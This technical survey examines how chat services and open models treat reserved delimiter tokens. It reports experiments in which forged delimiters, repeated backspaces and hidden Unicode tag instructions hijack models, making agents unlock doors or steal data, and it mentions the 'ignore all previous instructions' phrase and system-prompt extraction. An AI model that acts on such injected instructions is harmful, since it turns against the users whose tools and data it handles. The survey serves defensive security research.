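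If so, deleting `<|endoftext|>` from a message that contained nothing else could have caused a strange reply, just as parsing it could. The model's response to an empty message may then have changed over the two months, rather than the treatment of the delimiter. However, the string reportedly stayed on the screen in the earlier period, which suggests that the software was leaving it in place. I still think a change from parsing to deletion is more likely, but I'm not very confident.

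The reports also don't establish whether the deletion ran on OpenAI's servers or in the browser as the message was sent, since the page could have kept showing the original text in either case. They don't show whether it applied to the API, although the reply in the forum thread suggests it didn't. Preventing forged delimiters is the natural motive, but a developer who only wanted to stop tiktoken's errors could have written the same rule.

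A model can write the characters of `<|endoftext|>` with ordinary subwords, which shouldn't end anything. The change of subject suggests that GPT-4 output the single reserved id instead, but Carlini doesn't explain why it would do that when asked to remove some spaces.

If a service reports token counts, users can also check those, because deleted text shouldn't add to the count. Repeating the original prompt would be the simplest next step, but nobody appears to have published a retest of the bracket pattern on a recent model. ChatGPT has since moved to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so the evidence for deletion applies to the service in the GPT-4 period.

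### Pasted code that arrived altered in 2026

More recent complaints about ChatGPT's input concern ordinary code. In *Severe pasting issues, code gets mangled into markdown*, a post on OpenAI's forum, shodan (2026) reported that the model had been receiving altered versions of pasted text for two days. The examples included a short log, dated 8 August 2026, from a Windows program that packs files, and a very long command for creating a virtual machine. According to the post, the text changed after the user pressed send, and the model received something different from the message on the screen.

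The title attributes the problem to Markdown, a notation that uses ordinary punctuation for formatting. This is plausible for both examples. The log contains lines of three hyphens, which in Markdown can turn the text above them into a heading. The command contains many asterisks, which Markdown uses for italics and bold. Software that converts text to formatting and back can lose or change such characters, and a command missing one asterisk may fail or do something else.

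Other users suggested pasting without formatting or putting code between lines of triple backticks, which prevent Markdown from formatting it. But shodan was already using the plain-text shortcut for almost every paste. If the altered examples were also pasted that way, the cause was probably how ChatGPT processed the message when it was sent, not formatting copied with the text.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) list a likely cause. On 7 August, one day before the date in the log, OpenAI announced that text pasted into ChatGPT on the web would keep its headings, bold type, links and lists, both before and after the message was sent. However, the announcement mentions only text copied from Google Docs or another ChatGPT conversation, and OpenAI did not connect the change to the complaint.

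According to the release notes, ChatGPT also now turns any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment. OpenAI extended this rule to its Enterprise and Education customers on 4 August. Users can see the attachment before sending and can move the text back into the message with a button, whereas shodan found out about the altered code only afterwards.

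## Inferring hidden input handling from token counts and model replies

The ChatGPT users in those reports had little evidence beyond what appeared on their screens. Developers who use an API usually also get a count of the tokens in the prompt. They can often use that count and the model's reply to tell whether the service deleted a delimiter, parsed it as a control token or split it into ordinary subwords. Rejection is easier to recognise because it produces an error.

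### What an echo test can show

If a model repeats the string in an echo test exactly, the characters almost certainly reached it in some form, unless it could have guessed them. It might guess a delimiter, because a model trained on plenty of documentation can complete a familiar ChatML example from memory.

Hiding the string's position makes guessing harder. The tester numbers three slots, puts the delimiter in one of them at random, and asks which slot isn't empty. A model that never received the string would be right about a third of the time, so it would get five in a row by luck only once in 3⁵ = 243 attempts. Success shows that the model received something, but not whether it was the reserved id or the subwords.

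If a reply has a blank where the string should be, the string could have been deleted from either the input or the output. To find out which, the tester can ask the model to write the string in a form that an output filter wouldn't recognise, such as the word inside the brackets with a space after each letter. If the answer is correct, the input was intact and the string was removed from the output.

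A wrong or evasive answer proves very little on its own, as the glitch tokens showed.

### What a token count can show

Suppose a message is 12 tokens long, and the tester adds one delimiter and sends it again. If the count is still 12, software probably deleted the delimiter. A count of 13 suggests that the tokenizer turned the delimiter into one token. A count of 18 suggests that the tokenizer split it into six subwords, as the Phi-3 tokenizer does with `<|assistant|>` when the splitting option is on.

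None of these counts fully shows how the service handled the message. A count of 12 doesn't show whether the browser or the server deleted the string. It also doesn't prove that the model received the shortened message, because the service could count a cleaned copy and give the model the original.

A count of 13 has several possible explanations besides a control token. If the tester typed a space before the delimiter, deleting the delimiter may leave that space behind as an extra token. The software may have replaced the delimiter with a one-token placeholder. Or the string may be a single token with no control function, like the username ` davidjl` or Qwen's spare token `<|extra_0|>`. The tester can't tell from the count what the model learned to do with the tokens.

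A count of 18 is fairly good evidence that the delimiter was split, but software that rewrites angle brackets as HTML entities would also add several tokens. The number also depends on the neighbouring text. In Qwen's line of Python, the ends of the delimiter merged with the punctuation beside them, so it added fewer tokens than it would have on its own. A delimiter in the middle of a word can add more. If `keyboard` is one token, `key<|im_end|>board` may become three even when the tokenizer parses the delimiter, so the count rises by two instead of one.

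The tester can reduce these problems by sending several copies of the delimiter, each on its own line. For example, the tester can compare the token count for ten such lines with the count for ten lines that each contain an ordinary one-token word. If the system parses each delimiter as one token, the two counts should match. If it splits each delimiter into six tokens, the delimiter count should be 50 higher. If it deletes the delimiters, the count should be at least ten lower, because a tokenizer can also merge the blank lines left behind.

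The counts must also come from the same source. In Google's *Counting tokens*, the reference page for its Gemini models, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." is 10 tokens according to the counting function and 11 according to the usage data for the actual request. Google's examples with an image (263 and 264) and a video (300 and 301) also differ by one. A tester who took the first count from one source and the second from the other would mistake a deleted delimiter for a parsed one. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* adds that the input count includes system instructions and tools, so these must stay the same between tests. Anthropic's *Token counting* describes its count as an estimate that may include tokens the company adds automatically.

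Look-alike strings serve as controls. The table shows how many tokens each string should add, for a delimiter that splits into about six subwords.

| Text added | Software deletes listed delimiters | Software deletes any word in these brackets | Tokenizer parses delimiters | Tokenizer splits everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real delimiter | 0 | 0 | 1 | About 6 |
| A made-up word in the same brackets | About 6 | 0 | About 6 | About 6 |
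| The real delimiter with spaces inside the brackets | Several | Several | Several | Several |

The made-up word helps show whether the system uses a general deletion rule, as ChatGPT appears to have done in 2023, or a list of known delimiters. The spaced version should add several tokens under every policy. If it doesn't, some other rule is probably interfering, such as one that removes anything in angle brackets.

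### Numbered control strings in Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, an anonymous tester applied both methods to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the results as *Experimenting with Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and system tokens*. Others had claimed that the model used numbered strings as internal delimiters, including `<ctrl94>` and an end-of-message marker, `<ctrl97>`. The model's tokenizer wasn't public, so the tester couldn't look them up.

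Every numbered string in the prompt counted as one token. The model could repeat the strings whole or in parts and could discuss them, so the service had not deleted them from the input. But when the model wrote one, the API usually removed it, leaving a gap in the reply. Occasionally a string still appeared in the reply, and the tester thought this happened when the model spelled it out in ordinary subwords, which the filter missed.

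In the worked example, this is a count of 13 with a successful echo. The single token apparently didn't control anything in the input. The model treated the strings as ordinary text, and the separately reported count of its reasoning tokens showed no sign that they affected its reasoning. But if the model wrote `<ctrl97>` in its output while the API was sending the reply piece by piece, the reply stopped there. If the API was waiting to send the reply all at once, it returned an internal server error.

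The tester theorised that Gemini marks its reasoning with other, unknown tokens, and that a program then replaces them with numbered strings so that the API can identify what to filter. If so, the model never encounters the numbered strings in normal use and has no information about them.

The theory explains why the strings did nothing in a prompt, but it requires an extra replacement step that the tester couldn't explain. The theory also fits poorly with the echo test. A model that receives a token as a single id doesn't receive the token's letters, and can only have learned them from training. If Gemini had never encountered these tokens, it should have had trouble repeating them in parts.

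There are at least two other possible explanations. The counting software may treat each string as one token while the model receives it as subwords, so the count of one wouldn't show how the model reads the prompt. Or the strings may be real delimiters that Gemini learned to use only at certain points in its own output. A delimiter's effect can depend on where it appears, and Google may have trained the model to treat typed copies as text. The second explanation also accounts for `<ctrl97>` ending a reply. The published observations aren't enough to choose between the two, but neither requires a replacement step.

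### How GPT-3.5 lost track of its instructions

Dropbox's security team found that OpenAI's models could ignore text they had almost certainly received. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's tests with control characters, codes such as backspace and carriage return that once moved a printer or cursor. The team put carriage returns between a question about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a question about the meaning of life. GPT-3.5 answered both questions when one carriage return separated them, but only the second when there were 350.

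The team found that 4,000 real backspaces, about as many as the model had room for, made no difference. But 450 copies of the written form, a backslash followed by the letter `b`, were enough to make GPT-3.5 skip the first question. A terminal erases text when it receives the real character and prints the written one, so the results were the reverse of what you would expect if the model were obeying the characters and overwriting the first question, as it had appeared to be.

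In a second experiment, on 5 June 2023, the team told GPT-3.5 to answer only from a supplied context ("Hello, this is a test.") and to reply "I'm afraid I don't know that, Dave." to anything else. They asked six questions and put increasing numbers of written backspaces before each. The first batch had 331, one for every character before the question, which would have erased exactly the instructions if the backspaces had worked. Later batches added between 256 and 3,500 more.

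With 331 backspaces, GPT-3.5 still followed its instruction to refuse when asked to name a 1982 film about a computer program. With 256 more, it correctly answered *Tron*. When asked about the meaning of life, it reworded its refusal at 1,024 extra backspaces and gave an answer at 2,048. At 3,500, its replies were also unrelated to the questions. It answered "What is this?" with something about a cubic polynomial, and when asked for the first 100 words of the prompt, it gave 100 digits of π. A GPT-4 model with a 32,768-token context window behaved similarly, but only after 10,000 or more extra backspaces.

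The model received the instructions but disregarded them. If software had deleted them, the same number of backspaces should have removed them for every question, but the number varied with the question. The reworded refusal also suggests that the instruction still had some influence at that point. Each written backspace used one token, so even the longest prompt fitted within the 4,096-token limit and the service had no need to drop its beginning.

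### Repetition, length and competing text

In October 2023, Dropbox researchers put the word ` dog` between the same two questions 16,000 times, and GPT-3.5 again ignored the first question, so control characters weren't the cause. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) attributes the effect to repeated tokens of any kind. That doesn't explain why the 4,000 real backspaces didn't have this effect. The service may have stripped them before they reached the model, which a token count would have revealed, or the backspace token may not have had the effect.

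Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, propose a mechanism based on open models. A language model uses attention to weight the tokens it has read, and it usually gives the first token a disproportionate share. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks that token, and a few neurons in a later layer amplify the mark. But the first attention layer can't distinguish a long run of one token from the same token on its own, so it marks the repeated tokens too, and they draw attention away from the rest of the prompt.

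Yona and colleagues prove that when a prefix of k tokens is followed by n copies of a token x, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of x alone as n grows. In a simplified case where every token gets equal attention, this happens because the prefix's share of attention, k/(k + n), shrinks as n grows. An 80-token instruction followed by 3,831 backspaces would get about 2%.

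The number of copies needed ranged from 450 for a Llama 1 model to 4,000 for a Llama 3 model, and some words never produced the effect in Llama 2. Switching off the amplifying neurons reduced the abnormal signal, which is good evidence that they cause it in these models. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-3.5 this way, so the explanation for Dropbox's results remains an inference.

Models can also fail to use text that they demonstrably received, even without any repeated words. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, lengthened 1,000 multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens with irrelevant essays. A Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%, but an echo test would not have detected this, because the model could still recite 970 of them exactly. In an example with 25,000 spaces in the middle of an arithmetic problem,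 the reply stated that x2 equals 100 and, three steps later, that the value of x2 was unknown.

Du and colleagues attribute failures on long prompts to length itself. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for tasks that only require finding a fact. A small Qwen model's accuracy stayed at 96% or higher with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but fell to between 11% and 21% when the prompt included statements in the same form as the fact, some of which contradicted it. On multiple-choice questions, however, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%. The results come from small models, and length may matter more for reasoning than for lookup. Under either explanation, a missed instruction in a long prompt, especially one that also contains a competing instruction, is weak evidence that software deleted anything.

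### Characters that people can't see

Unicode tag characters can reach the model without the user seeing them, the opposite of a delimiter that the user sees but the model never receives as text. Unicode assigns a number to every character, and AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the tag block's range as U+E0000 to U+E007F. Tag characters were originally invisible labels for a text's language. They mirror the basic English character set, so the letter `L`, U+004C, has a tag version at U+E004C.

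Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* demonstrates this with a file that looks like an empty pair of square brackets. A script that prints each character's code shows twelve invisible characters between the brackets, which spell "Language Log". Some readers saw gibberish instead of empty brackets because their browsers had detected the wrong text encoding. WordPress, the software behind the blog, appears to remove tag characters from the text it stores.

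Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* reports that Riley Goodside, who posts about unusual model behaviour, got ChatGPT to call its image generator with pasted text that contained hidden instructions. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), several leading models tokenize invisible Unicode tag characters as ordinary text. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports a security company's finding that Gemini's software passed tag characters to the model unchanged.

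Even so, models rarely follow hidden instructions unprompted. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Without a hint that hidden text existed or a tool for running code, none of the models complied more than 1.1% of the time. With both, Claude Opus 4 gave the hidden answer every time when the instruction was in tag characters. GPT-5.2 almost never did, although it complied about 70% of the time when Graves used a different set of invisible characters.

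Graves suspects a difference between the companies' tokenizers. A token count could test part of this. The hidden instruction "Reply VIOLET" takes twelve tag characters. If they add nothing to the count, the service has probably deleted them. If they add to it, GPT-5.2 received them but either couldn't decode them or didn't act on them. Anyone can check suspicious pasted text the same way, by retyping the visible part and comparing the counts.

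### Recited prompts and changing services

Some users go beyond testing single strings and ask a model to recite its hidden system message. In early 2024, a tweet with close to two million views claimed to reveal ChatGPT's. People who tried the same request got a long text, mostly about the model's tools, that stayed much the same for weeks. But the tweet's version had extra lines, including one against giving everyone in an occupation the same race or gender. Those lines were missing from other people's results and even from a video the tweet's author had posted as a demonstration. Some of the extra lines closely resembled text that had been on Reddit since the previous October.

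The extra lines could have appeared by chance, since models choose their words partly at random. OpenAI could have been testing different prompts on different users. Somebody could also have made the lines up, which is probably the simplest explanation, given the video. Repeating the request helps rule out random invention, but a model can recite the same false text consistently, for example because it learned a supposed prompt from the web. A better check is to try the request on a system whose prompt the tester wrote and measure how much the recited version differs from the original. It also helps to calibrate echo tests this way, using an open model with a known tokenizer.

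Results also go out of date. In October 2023, OpenAI's API accepted long runs of a single token. By 4 January 2024 it rejected them, but on 8 January Breitenbach and Wood found that it still accepted repeated two-token phrases. They reported this to OpenAI on 24 January, and by 29 January the API rejected the phrases too. Two people who ran the same probe a few weeks apart could have reached opposite conclusions and both been correct. A website and an API for the same model may also treat input differently, so a useful report has to give the date, the model and how the message was sent.

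Token counts and model replies can narrow down what the model received, but they can't isolate the effect of the reserved id. To isolate it, researchers such as Zhan and colleagues run open models and choose the token ids directly.

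## Controlled experiments on what a reserved token adds to its text

When a typed `<|im_start|>` changes a model's reply, the model may be responding to the reserved id, or it may be responding to the layout of a chat prompt, in which case ordinary subwords would have the same effect. To measure how much the id adds, Zhan and colleagues gave four families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same delimiters as reserved ids and as ordinary subwords.

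### The attack

They measured the difference with prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material a model works on. The attack is most dangerous for agents, which are models that can use tools to do things such as send email or move money. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024; a different Zhan) is a benchmark for such agents. In one case, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews on a health app. The agent calls a tool to fetch the reviews, and the text of one review is an order to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent books it.

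The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 hidden instructions, which gives 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions are for direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door (510 cases), and 32 are for stealing data, such as medical records (544 cases). In the original tests, 24% of the attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent, and 47% succeeded when each hidden instruction began with an order to ignore all previous instructions.

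The 2026 experiments used forged delimiters instead of that order. The poisoned tool result closed the tool's message, opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and reopened a user message. An attack counted as successful if the model's next output called the attacker's tool. For data theft, this test was looser than the original, which also required the agent to send the stolen data to the attacker.

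### Four encodings of the same attack

Every case ran in four versions. Reserved encodes the forged text as a default tokenizer would, with reserved ids for the delimiters. Split keeps the same characters but encodes the delimiters as ordinary subwords. This lengthens the prompt by 31 to 33 tokens on Llama-3.1 and 15 to 17 on Qwen3-8B, and a different token sequence can affect a model by itself, so comparing only Reserved and Split would not isolate the effect of the reserved ids. Matched therefore keeps the reserved ids but cuts ordinary words at the start of the tool result into extra pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as Split. Plaintext has no delimiters and labels the roles with words such as `System:`.

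These are the success rates for direct harm:

| Condition | Forged delimiters | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved ids | 98.2% | 84.8% |
| Matched | Reserved ids, plus extra tokens elsewhere | 97.8% | 83.4% |
| Split | Ordinary subwords | 39.7% | 75.3% |
| Plaintext | None | 51.6% | 20.4% |

Zhan and colleagues define the identity gap as

identity gap = success(Matched) − success(Split).

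For Llama-3.1, the rounded rates give 97.8 − 39.7 = 58.1 percentage points. The reported gap is 58.2, presumably because it was calculated before rounding. The extra tokens in Matched lower the attacker's rate by less than half a point, so losing the ids causes nearly all of the drop.

Plaintext makes it possible to work out what the forged delimiters gain over an ordinary injection. This gain has two parts:

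success(Matched) − success(Plaintext) = identity gap + [success(Split) − success(Plaintext)].

On Llama-3.1, the attacker's total advantage is 46.2. The reserved ids add 58.1, and the delimiters' text subtracts 11.9 because spelled-out delimiters do worse than plain words. On Qwen3-8B, the total is 63.0, and most of it comes from the text, which adds 54.9, while the ids add 8.1.

Qwen3-8B is also sensitive to the exact spelling. When the researchers capitalised the first letter of each spelled-out delimiter, which left the token count unchanged, the attacker's score fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but rose slightly on Llama-3.1. Qwen3-8B has apparently learned what those characters mean even as ordinary subwords, perhaps from documentation and code in its training data that print ChatML as text.

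### How firm the gaps are

The other two models, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, resembled Llama-3.1, with gaps of 60.0 and 58.6 points on direct harm. On data theft, the gap was 50.2 points for Llama-3.1, 65.5 for GLM-4.5 and 39.3 for Seed-OSS-36B. Qwen3-8B had no detectable gap on data theft. A larger Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, had a gap of 18.0 points on direct harm.

Each main result uses 400 cases, each run under every encoding. A case in which the attack has the same outcome under Matched and Split gives no information about the effect of the ids. If b cases succeed only under Matched and c succeed only under Split, the gap is (b − c)/400. On direct harm, b − c is about 233 for Llama-3.1 and about 32 for Qwen3-8B.

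Thirty-two cases is few enough for chance to matter, because identical runs did not give identical results. The software always chose the most probable next token, but it processed requests in batches, and the arithmetic varied slightly with what else was in the batch. Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes changed from one run to the next. Zhan and colleagues therefore repeated each experiment three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. Qwen3-8B's gap on direct harm is probably real but small. It met this standard at first, failed it in two fresh samples of 400 cases, where it shrank to 4.9 and 6.9 points, and met it again on all 510 direct-harm cases, where it was 7.1 points.

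The gap also depends on how the attacker arranges the forged messages. With two other arrangements of the same delimiters, Qwen3-8B's gap was zero in one and 18.8 points in the other, while Llama-3.1's was 54.6 and 61.5 points. A forged second tool result, made only of tool-protocol tokens, was a weaker attack than the forged system message on every model that has such tokens, but it still had identity gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points.

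### Could unusual splitting explain the gap?

Matched controls account for the number of tokens, but models might also handle text badly when it is split in unfamiliar ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks. They randomly split the prompts into smaller tokens than the tokenizer would produce, all from the model's vocabulary. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7%, and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. With one token per character, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

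Llama-3.1 lost about an eighth of its performance when entire questions were split into unusual tokens. Splitting only the forged delimiters cut the attack's success by about three fifths, which is hard to explain by a general difficulty with unusual tokens.

Llama-3.1 does cope less well with non-canonical tokenization outside English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports a similar test in 27 languages, with average losses of 23.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.4% for Qwen3-8B. Even the larger loss is far below three fifths, and InjecAgent's cases are in English.

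But neither study split any delimiters, so their evidence is indirect. The controls in the injection experiments are better evidence. Split uses the pieces the tokenizer normally produces for these characters. Matched contains the unnatural pieces, and the attack works almost as well with them. If unnatural pieces do weaken the attack, they make the measured gap too small.

The position of the odd pieces mattered on Llama-3.1 but made little difference on the other models. Matched normally puts them about 25 tokens before the first delimiter. When Zhan and colleagues put them directly after a delimiter instead, the attack on Llama-3.1 lost 14.5 points, and the gap fell to 44.1. Disruption close to the delimiter may therefore explain some of Llama-3.1's gap, but not most of it.

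### Reasoning as a substitute for the id

Qwen3-8B writes a block of reasoning before it acts, and a setting in its chat template turns this off. With reasoning off, its identity gap on direct harm grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Attacks with reserved ids succeeded slightly more often, while the success rate of attacks with subwords fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. On Qwen3-32B, the gap roughly doubled, from 17.6 to 34.7 points. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a reserved id makes the model act on the forged message directly, whereas with subwords the model has to work out from the text that a new message has begun.

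Attacks with reserved ids worked just as well with reasoning off, which suggests that turning it off didn't simply make Qwen3-8B worse at calling tools. In a run that tested both settings on the same cases, 25% of the Split outputs contained no tool call with reasoning on, and 64% contained none with reasoning off. These are almost exactly the shares of attacks that failed. So when the subword attack failed, Qwen3-8B usually called no tool at all, and hardly ever called the user's tool.

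This fits the claim that reasoning can substitute for the missing id, but it doesn't prove that the model's reasoning is about message boundaries. To show that, someone would have to check whether the reasoning blocks mention a new system message.

### An earlier study that found no effect

Deng and colleagues had already tried splitting delimiters on the same Qwen3-8B model, in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), and found almost no effect. According to Zhan and colleagues, when Deng's team split the role markers into single characters, the probability of the tool call that the attacker wanted fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. Deng's team concluded that the attack relies on tag-like syntax, not on special tokens.

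Zhan and colleagues reply that this measure was too close to its ceiling to show an effect. They applied it to the 209 of their own 400 cases in which the forged delimiters succeeded and plain words failed. On Qwen3-8B, the average probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%, nearly as small a drop as the original one. On Llama-3.1, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%. When they counted successful attacks on Qwen3-8B instead of averaging probabilities, the per-character split lowered the success rate by 54 points.

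A small change in a probability near 100% can be a large change in odds. The split lowered the probability from 99.998% to 99.860%, which reduced the odds about seventyfold, from about 50,000:1 to about 700:1. But even at 700:1 the attack should almost always succeed, so this effect alone doesn't explain the loss of 54 points.

The way the measure works probably explains the rest. In the replication, the researchers supplied the opening of a tool call and looked only at which tool the model would name next. But the subword attacks on Qwen3-8B failed because the model called no tool. If per-character attacks fail in the same way, the measure misses those failures because it starts the tool call for the model.

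Deng and colleagues were still partly right about this model, since the text of the delimiters accounts for most of the attack's success on Qwen3-8B when its reasoning is on. They also used a template that an automated search had optimised, and Zhan and colleagues did not rerun it. One of the other arrangements Zhan and colleagues tried succeeded about 94% of the time on Qwen3-8B under every encoding. An attack that strong leaves little room for the ids to improve it, and the optimised template may have been equally strong.

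Per-character splitting also removes more than the id. On Qwen3-8B it did about 47 points worse than the normal subword split, although neither version contains a reserved id. Zheng and colleagues offer a possible reason, based on their finding that Llama-3.1 could repeat a word split into unusual pieces 92% of the time but could barely beat chance at telling such a word from a misspelled one. If Qwen3-8B is similar, it may process a delimiter split into single characters as a misspelled one, and it performs poorly with misspelled delimiters. The 54 points from per-character splitting then combine the loss of the id with damage to the text, so the 8 points from the normal split are the better estimate of what the id adds on this model.

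### Another test, with a smaller average effect

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, made a similar comparison in the same month and found a much smaller average effect. They gave five open-weight models simple tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, and hid an instruction at the end of the text. The instruction worked 62.4% of the time on its own. After a forged assistant reply and the start of a new user message, it worked 92.8% of the time with the delimiters in ordinary subwords and 99.9% with reserved ids. The forged text therefore added 30.4 points, and the reserved ids added another 7.1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 58-point gap, the ids added 0.3.

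The two results are compatible. The subword attacks in this test already succeeded 99.7% of the time on Llama-3.1, so the reserved ids could add almost nothing. Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the system message, saying that the user's message was data and that any instruction inside it should be ignored. With the warning, the plain injection succeeded on Llama-3.1 only about 4% of the time. The forged turn succeeded 50.0% of the time in subwords and 98.3% with reserved ids, a difference of 48.3 points, which is close to the InjecAgent result.

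On Ministral-3-8B, a small Mistral model, the reserved ids made a difference of 75.7 points after the warning. They made little difference on Google's Gemma-4-31B, where the warning stopped nearly every attack, or on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, where it stopped almost none. The effect of a reserved id evidently depends on the context as well as the model, and is greatest when something makes the model less likely to follow the text but a convincing boundary can still get it to do so. Instructions are more suspicious in a tool result than in a user's message, which may be why InjecAgent shows such large gaps without any added warning.

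This also applies to forged tool results. In the same experiments with the warning, Qwen3.8-27B obeyed 53.4% of forged tool results written with reserved ids and 0.7% of those written with subwords. Forged user turns succeeded on that model 45.9% of the time with reserved ids and 41.2% without them.

Reserved ids can also make an attack less successful. When Yang and colleagues forged a system message, without the warning, Llama-3.1 complied 25.7% of the time with reserved ids and 90.9% with subwords. Their forged text ended with an empty user message. With reserved ids, the model therefore had to answer an empty message and the instruction was in an earlier one, whereas with subwords the instruction was still part of the message it was answering. That probably explains some of the difference, but the forged system message in the InjecAgent experiments had much the same layout and succeeded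 98% of the time on the same model with reserved ids. Whether the forged text is in a user's message or a tool result also seems to matter, but nobody has yet compared the two directly.

Yang and colleagues had no equivalent of Matched, so their comparison doesn't control for the extra tokens. Those tokens reduced the attacker's success only slightly in the other experiments, so the missing control is unlikely to have changed the results much.

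### Complete agent tasks

InjecAgent stops at the next tool call, so it can't show whether an attacker would ultimately achieve their goal. *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic agent tasks with 629 security test cases, runs an agent through a whole task and then checks whether the attacker succeeded. On 409 pairings of a user's task with an attack, Zhan and colleagues found identity gaps of 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

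These gaps are small partly because few attacks succeed over a whole task. On banking tasks, the attack on Llama-3.1 succeeded 19.1% of the time under Matched and 6.7% under Split. The 12.4-point gap is 65% of the Matched rate, compared with 59% on InjecAgent. In relative terms, the reserved ids mattered about as much to this model in complete tasks as in single steps.

The effect on Qwen3-8B varied much more between kinds of task. On travel tasks, splitting the delimiters cut the attack's success rate from 30.2% to 4.7%, a far bigger proportional drop than on InjecAgent. On tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, it cut the rate only from 42.0% to 33.3%.

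### Replacing the vector

A reserved id can affect the model only through the vector it selects. Zhan and colleagues tested this by leaving the Reserved prompt as it was and replacing only the vectors at the positions of the delimiters. Unlike splitting, this changes neither the length of the prompt nor the position of anything in it. They ran all 510 direct-harm cases:

| Vector at each delimiter's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
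|---|---|---|
| The delimiter's own | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| Another reserved token's | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the delimiter's subwords | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| For comparison: Split | 39.8% | 78.2% |

"Nearest" means the ordinary token whose vector points in the most similar direction. On Llama-3.1, this vector restored the whole attack, although the token has no reserved id and no role in the chat format. The attack on that model therefore doesn't need a reserved token, only a vector close enough to the reserved token's, so defences that only look for known delimiter strings could miss it.

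More surprisingly, the attack on Llama-3.1 stayed almost at full strength when the researchers replaced every forged delimiter's vector with that of another reserved token, `<|python_tag|>`. That token opens a call to a built-in tool and has nothing to do with starting a system message, so the model can't have been relying on a precise meaning in each delimiter's own vector. It may respond to something that reserved vectors have in common and take the rest of the structure from the role names and layout, which were still there.

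The Qwen3-8B column is much weaker evidence. Matched succeeded 82.7% of the time, only 4.5 points more than Split, and two runs of identical prompts could differ by 1.4 points. Repeating the experiment with reasoning off would be more informative, because there would be a gap of about 50 points to explain with the vectors.

The researchers also looked for subwords that could imitate the reserved vector. For each delimiter, they chose the split whose average vector was closest to the reserved one. `<|im_start|>`, for example, has 90 possible splits in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary. Restoring the reserved ids still added 46.8 points on Llama-3.1 and 42.8 on Qwen3-8B. With Qwen3-8B's normal split, restoring them added only 8 points, even though that split's average vector is further from the reserved one. This suggests that familiar pieces help the attacker on Qwen3-8B more than resemblance between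 the vectors does.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Zhan and colleagues suggest that delimiters get their authority from chat training, where reserved delimiters occur only at real message boundaries. The model can therefore learn to treat their vectors as a sign that a new message with instructions has begun. If this is right, the reserved form should have little or no extra effect on a base model.

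They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Seed-OSS-36B. Base models don't end their turn properly, so counting their tool calls would not have been fair. The researchers instead supplied the start of a tool call and compared the model's logits, the raw scores that it turns into probabilities, for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. This table shows how much the attacker's lead grew when the delimiters had reserved ids instead of subwords, at equal token count:

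| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

An increase of 0.68 about doubles the odds of the attacker's tool relative to the user's, and an increase of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. The reserved ids had no clear advantage over the subwords in any base model, and the subwords did better in two. Instruction tuning shifted all three models towards the reserved ids, while the effect of the extra tokens stayed about the same.

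The direction of the change supports the researchers' account, but its size is puzzling. Seed-OSS-36B had a gap of nearly 59 points in successful attacks but a preference of only 0.33 on this measure. This may be partly because every model's tool call began in Qwen's format, which Seed-OSS-36B doesn't normally use. The measure also supplies the start of the tool call, so it doesn't capture whether the ids affect the model's choice to call a tool at all.

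Instruction tuning also changes much more than the delimiters. A stricter test would be to train two copies of one base model on the same conversations, one with reserved delimiters and one with the same delimiters split into subwords. Zheng and colleagues ran a related experiment on a small Llama base model, although they were studying how well it tolerates text split into tokens in unusual ways. After training with the plain labels `Question:` and `Answer:`, the model handled such prompts about as well as it did after training with the chat template. Without any labels, its replies became much worse. A model can evidently learn from plain words where one speaker stops and another starts, so a reserved token's influence probably comes from its consistent use in training.

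### Hosted services

In all of these experiments, the researchers ran the models themselves, so the results are not evidence about ChatGPT or any other service that accepts only text. The two papers that compare reserved ids with subwords most directly are preprints from September 2026, and other researchers have had little time to check them.

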